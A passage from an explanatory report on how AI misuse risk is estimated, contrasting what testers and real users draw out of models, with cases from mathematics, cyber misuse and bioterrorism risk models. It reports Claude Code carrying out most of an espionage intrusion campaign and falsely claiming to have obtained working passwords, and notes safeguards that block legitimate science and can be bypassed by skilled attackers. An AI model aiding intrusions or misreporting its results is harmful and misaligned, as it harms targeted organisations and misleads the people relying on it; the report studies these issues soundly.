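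The two Opus 5 scores may also come from different games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the official scores come from a set of games that is not fully public. Developers can also tune a scaffold on the public games, so part of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Symbolica's comparison uses public games for both scores, but its scaffold could still have been tuned to them. Even so, the model's hidden ability would be small only if tuning explained nearly all of the rise from 0.25% to 36%.

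Scaffolds add less when a model already does well on a test. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that 350 lines of code raised GPT-5.2's score on an older version of the benchmark by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20.

### New mathematics from a public model

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for about 60 years. It was one of more than a thousand posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model Price used, GPT-5.4 Pro, was available to any ChatGPT Pro subscriber. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he gave it only the problem statement.

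The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős defined a score for such sets and guessed that its maximum would approach one as the numbers in the set became larger. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture in 2022, tried to prove this one and got stuck. Researchers had all begun with similar standard steps. The model instead used a formula well known in neighbouring areas of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply here.

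Price's skill at prompting cannot explain much of this, because he used a single prompt and did not know the problem's history. His main contribution was deciding to try. He often gave Erdős problems to the model to see what would happen, and he sent promising results to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who realised that this result was special.

The experts contributed afterwards. Lichtman called the model's original proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, then wrote a shorter version that made the main idea clear. An amateur could get the proof out of the model, but needed other people to judge whether it was any good. This is less of an obstacle in mathematics than in biology, where an amateur who wants to cause harm can't post a plan online and ask experts to check it.

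An ordinary benchmark could not have included this problem, because benchmark questions need known answers. Testers could have given the model a list of open problems, but specialists would have had to read every plausible attempt. Thousands of hobbyists can share that work, and they choose problems that no testing team would have had time for.

Results from AI companies do not show that users have outdone the testers, because a company's staff can use unreleased models and far more computing power than a subscriber. About a month after Price's success, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved another Erdős conjecture, about 80 years old, on distances between points. MAA's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* attributes the result largely to the fact that the AI assumed Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until it found a counterexample. Will Sawin, a number theorist at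 Princeton, soon improved on the AI's result.

### Misuse by skilled and motivated people

Criminals and spies also have strong reasons to get the most out of a model, and AI companies sometimes disclose what these users achieved. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the second campaign, with people stepping in for a small number of important decisions.

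These cases show that people outside Anthropic could combine the model with other software well enough to do serious damage. They are weaker evidence that the attackers got more from Claude than Anthropic's testers had. Testers mostly use practice networks and set exercises, so there is no common score for comparing their results with the attackers'. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out.

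In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which is easier for a skilled group than for a beginner. This fits the assumption in OpenAI's gpt-oss study that the user to worry about in cybersecurity is already skilled. The extortion case is a partial exception, because an AI agent seems to have let one person do work that would once have needed a team.

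Disclosures also leave out misuse that a company failed to detect or chose not to publish. With downloadable models, there may be nobody able to detect misuse.

### How common are these cases?

Nobody knows how often users outdo testers, mainly because people report successes and rarely mention failures. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped solve about 100 of Erdős's 1,179 problems. In some cases, the AI only found an existing solution that mathematicians had overlooked. Scientific American reports that many of the AI solutions were less original than they first appeared.

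The 8% is a share of problems, not of attempts. Price, Barreto and many other people had been giving ChatGPT Erdős problems since late 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they made 50,000 attempts in total, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. They would expect about five successes, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Newspapers would report the five successes, but a person making one attempt would still almost certainly fail.

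The same problem affects scaffolds. A company that sells software for agents has more reason to publish a score of 99.95% than an attempt that made no difference. Wallace and colleagues published techniques that barely improved gpt-oss, so their study is a better guide to what a typical attempt achieves.

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from simulated conversations, but only for the situations they chose to simulate. OpenAI could measure the rate in ordinary use. In October 2025 it estimated that its recent changes had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the first would leave a hundred times as many people with a bad answer.

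## Choosing between worst-case and expected-use risk estimates

The risk from rare failures and unusually capable users depends on how many there are and what harm they cause. Anyone estimating a model's risk therefore has to decide which users to assume. A worst-case estimate assumes the most capable plausible user, getting as much out of the model as they can, while an expected-use estimate weights outcomes by how people actually use the model.

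### Adding up the groups

Both kinds of estimate can start from the same sum. Divide the people who might use a model into groups, multiply four numbers for each group, and add up the results:

*expected harm = sum over all groups of (number of people × chance that a person makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds)*

The chance of success depends on how much of the model's ability the group draws out, so a benchmark score alone is not enough to estimate that chance.

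Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 10 skilled people all try to use a model to cause the same disaster.

| Group | People | Chance of success for each | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Skilled people | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,010 | | 0.11 |

The skilled people are 1% of the total but account for 91% of expected successes. If a researcher measured the typical attacker's chance of success, 1 in 100,000, and applied it to all 1,010 people, the estimate would be eleven times too low. Assuming instead that everyone was as good as the skilled people would give about ten expected successes, which is 92 times too high.

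An expected-use estimate is right if it includes the ten skilled people, but a trial that recruited 50 of the 1,010 people at random would have about a 60% chance of including none of the ten.

The sum can also be used to compare improvements in a model. A large uplift among novices can matter less than a modest one among skilled people. A new version that made the novices ten times as likely to succeed would add 0.09 expected successes, while one that only doubled the skilled people's chances would add 0.1.

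### When poor elicitation is the danger

The harm from weapons comes from users who succeed in drawing out the model's ability, while the harm from everyday medical advice comes from users who fail to. For medical advice, an estimate based on the model's full ability therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

Based on the chatbots' own scores in the Oxford trial, about 50 in 1,000 patients would fail to name a relevant condition. Based on users' results, more than 650 would, about thirteen times as many. About 440 patients would choose the wrong level of care based on the chatbots' scores, compared with at least 560 based on users' results.

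A cautious company therefore has to make opposite assumptions about its users in the two fields. It should imagine a weapon-maker who uses the model's full ability, but a patient who leaves out symptoms and misunderstands the answer. An improvement can also lower one risk and raise the other. If a model gets better at answering vague questions, it will give better advice to patients, but also to novices with bad intentions.

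### The case for assuming the most capable user

The main argument for worst-case estimates is that one successful attack could kill thousands, so the few people with the best chance of carrying one out can account for more of the expected harm than everyone else combined.

Users also keep learning and tools keep improving after a trial ends, and one skilled person can do the hard part for everybody else. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a case of such reuse that didn't involve AI. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer). Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry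 and $10 billion for NotPetya.

The attackers did not need the skill to develop those tools themselves. They were hardly amateurs, since states have been behind the recent major worm attacks. But the case shows how quickly a group's chance of success can change when someone else shares the part of an attack that is hard to obtain. An estimate that treats each group's ability as fixed would not account for that change.

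The argument for worst-case estimates is strongest for models with downloadable weights. A company cannot recall such a model, so the relevant measure is the most capability anyone will draw out of it for as long as people use it.

People who prefer expected-use estimates can accept all of this and still object to assuming the worst throughout. In their view, skilled users, future tools and shared results all belong in the estimate, but with realistic numbers. Pessimistic assumptions also compound, because the four numbers are multiplied together. If each is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high.

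The problem with this reply is that nobody knows who the ten skilled people are, or whether there are only ten. If one success would be a catastrophe, overestimating the risk may well do less harm than underestimating it. How much less depends on what a company or government does in response to the estimate.

### The case for counting actual use

Worst-case tests cannot show which models need stronger safeguards if every new model passes, as is now common on biology benchmarks. Trials with people can still reveal differences between models, because most novices in the laboratory failed even with AI. However, a trial of 153 people could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, so a worst-case estimate may still detect a danger that the trial did not.

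METR points out that safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, which will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile despite this, a company needs to know roughly how much harm the safeguard prevents. A worst-case estimate describes what could happen, often without including how likely it is.

The third argument is that an AI model is responsible only for what it adds to existing means. Researchers call this the marginal risk:

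*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI model − expected harm without it*

In the invented example, suppose each skilled person's chance of success is 0.9% without AI and 1% with it, and each novice's is 1 in a million without AI and 1 in 100,000 with it. AI would then add 0.01 expected successes among the skilled people and 0.009 among the novices. The skilled people would still account for 91% of the total risk, but for only about half of the risk that AI added.

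The same correction applies to medicine. Of the about 650 failures per 1,000 Oxford patients, the chatbots added only about 130. The rest would have happened even if people had used their usual sources.

In a study of fraud, UK AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. It scored 67.5% of answers low on whether they gathered information better than a basic web search would, and 88.5% low on how easily someone could act on them. This suggests that the models gave limited help with fraud on average. But about 2,300 answers did not score low on the second measure, and a determined fraudster can keep asking until they get a useful answer.

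Sceptics have made similar points about biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed earlier research and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative or limited in its methods. Researchers have since run much better trials, which weakens the complaint about evidence, but it is still unclear what AI adds.

The answer also depends on the baseline. A company needs a fixed baseline to avoid the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk with that in a world where attackers make little or no use of AI.

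### An estimate for bioterrorism

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has done a numerical calculation of this kind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates only the chance that an individual, or a group of up to five people, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states and larger terrorist groups.

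Righetti considers three groups and multiplies six numbers for each. The table shows the first four, with and without AI. Its last two rows are not in Righetti's report but follow from multiplying the other rows.

| | Biologists with doctorates | People with science degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
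| Could make it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of expected attacks without AI | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of expected attacks with AI | 21% | 60% | 18% |

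(Righetti labels the fourth row as the chance that someone stops the attacker, but the results only add up if it is the chance of success.)

For every group, Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. With AI, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to discover more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

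User skill affects the risk estimate mainly through the chance of success in the laboratory. Righetti bases this chance on assumed results from people using AI, rather than on a benchmark score. The scenario assumes that a randomized trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to rebuild an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Both results measure what novices achieve with a model, so they already reflect any failure to draw out its abilities.

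The models that Active Site tested in 2025 probably fell short of the laboratory threshold. The upper limit of the trial's confidence interval for uplift on its core tasks was nearly 7 percentage points. The comparison is loose because participants had only eight weeks and worked on easier tasks with a harmless virus. There is no comparable result for current models.

Persistence matters as well as skill. Righetti assumes, based on past terrorist plots and a survey, that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. The median forecaster in the survey gave someone with a science degree a 0.8% chance of success after three months of trying and a 7% chance after a year. Together, these figures imply 63% of the successes would come from people who try for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to help the many people who would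 otherwise quit within six months. This is a reason to pay attention to ordinary users, because few of them will spend months learning how to get the best out of a model.

The least certain input is how many people would try. Righetti assumes that better odds would double the share of non-biologists who make an attempt. Without that assumption, the chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 0.7% a year instead of about 1%. The inputs also reinforce one another. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the laboratory success rate of people with science degrees to 10% results in fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to try to one in a million results in fewer than 33,000, but raising both results in more than 100,000.

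Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate. Their combined median was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's figures. But they had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's. The experts' median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, whereas Righetti's estimate rose sevenfold.

The uncertainty within each estimate is larger than these disagreements. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. The headline death tolls are medians from simulations. The average would be higher because a small share of the simulations produce enormous numbers of deaths. A decision based on expected harm should use the average.

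Righetti concludes that the scenario would justify action but not an overreaction, and compares targeted safeguards to seat belts, which made cars safer without a ban on cars.

### Should testers worry more about novices or experts?

Righetti's figures help with a long-running dispute about whom to test. The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts and that AI can add more to what they could do alone. Some trained biologists can probably already make a dangerous virus, so for them AI may only save time.

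The opposing argument is that experts will benefit first. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they may get dangerous help from a model long before a novice can. If companies wait for a trial to show that novices succeed, the warning may come too late. Several known attackers also had scientific training. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, of sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained members, gave up on biological weapons after several failures and used sarin, a nerve agent, instead.

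Righetti's numbers support each side on a different question. Biologists with doctorates are less than 0.1% of the people in the table but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks without AI. However, people without such doctorates account for nearly 90% of the increase that AI causes. A government that wants to know where the danger is today should therefore look at experts, while a company that wants to know how much danger its model might add should look closely at novices.

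That division assumes that everyone's attacks would be equally deadly. If AI enabled biologists to cause epidemics four times as deadly as other people's, biologists would account for about half of the expected deaths with AI instead of a fifth. Experts therefore matter more if the main fear is a new kind of weapon, and novices if it is wider access to known weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic separate their lower and higher danger thresholds in roughly this way.

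There is much less evidence about experts. METR explains that they are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Anthropic's planning trials with biologists provide some evidence, but they had about a dozen participants per group and involved no laboratory work. METR recommends that researchers start piloting studies of experts now, before they need the results.

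### Risk models for cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI has built similar models for cyberattacks, where there is more data on past attacks and their costs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine scenarios. For each one, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

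The researchers account for user skill by specifying the type of attacker and using expert judgement. Each scenario has an attacker on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. Experts then imagine a model that can reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate what that attacker could do with full access to it. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a particular type of malware.

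The benchmark scores the model on its own, and the experts guess how much of that ability attackers would realize. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because trials with people are expensive and cover only the models tested, so their results soon go out of date. That is a sensible reason, but relying on benchmarks means that nobody has measured the step from what a model can do to what an attacker gets out of it. In ChatBench, even for multiple-choice questions, a model's own accuracy was a fairly weak guide to the accuracy of the people using it.

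AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more, so a company that tested only one type of user could miss much of the increase. The estimates are tentative. Nine human experts worked through one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the others. In the scenario both assessed, the language models tended to predict less uplift than the humans did for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

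The researchers did find some evidence that expert review can catch bad inputs. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer was checking, and the reviewer objected to all three. But these were estimates for attacks without AI, for which the reviewer could draw on past cases.

Halstead and Righetti start from a hypothetical study of people instead of a benchmark. In the study, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop the kind of tool that made WannaCry and NotPetya possible. Under their risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm attack. The median respondent in their survey thought it would about triple the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents.

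The estimate assumes a middling user but a worst-case release, in which anyone can download the model and it has no safeguards. Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could get around them. If so, the assumed user's skill affects which policies make sense as well as the size of the estimate. Refusals and monitoring make most sense against novices. Against experts, it may be more useful to let defenders use a new model first, though several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough.

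The survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked too late. They could not rule out that a downloadable version without safeguards would already reach this level.

### What forecasters expect

Another way to turn test results into a risk estimate is to ask people for the estimate directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 and how various test results would change it.

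| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Oddly, the experts raised their estimate more for the test score than for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. They may have thought that a model with such a score would also help skilled people, or the difference may be noise. Either way, they treated a standalone score as very strong evidence of danger.

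Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Novices in Active Site's trial could use o3 that summer, but did no better on the core tasks than those with only the internet. This suggests that the experts overestimated how much of the model's ability an untrained person could use. It doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger, because the trial involved only novices.

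In a later survey that asked about results from people, Parry and colleagues found that the median forecast for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in novices' success raised the median forecast only about fourfold. This makes sense because AI help in the laboratory does not change how many people want to cause an outbreak, and some outbreaks would be accidents.

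Forecasts like these can include considerations that a formula leaves out, but they make it hard to see what people disagree about. Before the laboratory results were known, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk below 0.005% and a quarter put it above 1%, at least a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts. They may have been partly learning from the evidence and partly moving towards the group.

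### Regular trials and the ability to reverse a release

Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too little time for a long laboratory trial. In a post for METR, Righetti proposes that companies keep running benchmarks on every model while researchers run in-depth trials, perhaps twice a year at first. Each trial would show whether the conclusions companies drew from benchmarks were right. If novices gained little from a model with a high score, for instance, a similar score for the next model would be less alarming.

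The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. A company might put a model on its servers in January, learn from a trial in June that novices can do more with it than the company had predicted from benchmarks, and then tighten the safeguards. Righetti argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

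This depends heavily on the safeguards already in place. Righetti estimates that if AI crossed the laboratory and planning thresholds with no safeguards, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 6,000 in the six months between trials, which few people would call tolerable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI safeguards and checks on DNA orders together removed about 90% of the added risk. If the same were true here, a six-month delay would add about 600 expected deaths. That is still a lot, and an AI company cannot require DNA suppliers to check their orders.

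Righetti therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and consider in advance which results would make them act. Using safeguards early also gives a company time to adjust them so that they block fewer harmless questions.

None of this works for a model with downloadable weights, because people will keep their copies after a bad result. The decision to publish weights therefore calls for a worst-case estimate that includes further training, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. For a model on a company's own servers, an expected-use estimate is a reasonable guide as long as the company keeps checking how people use the model and can respond quickly.

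Even then, the company cannot take back a hacking tool or laboratory protocol that a user has already obtained from the model. The hacking tools leaked in 2017 caused billions of dollars of damage within two months. For help that an attacker needs only once, a worst-case estimate is safer even when the company can change the model.
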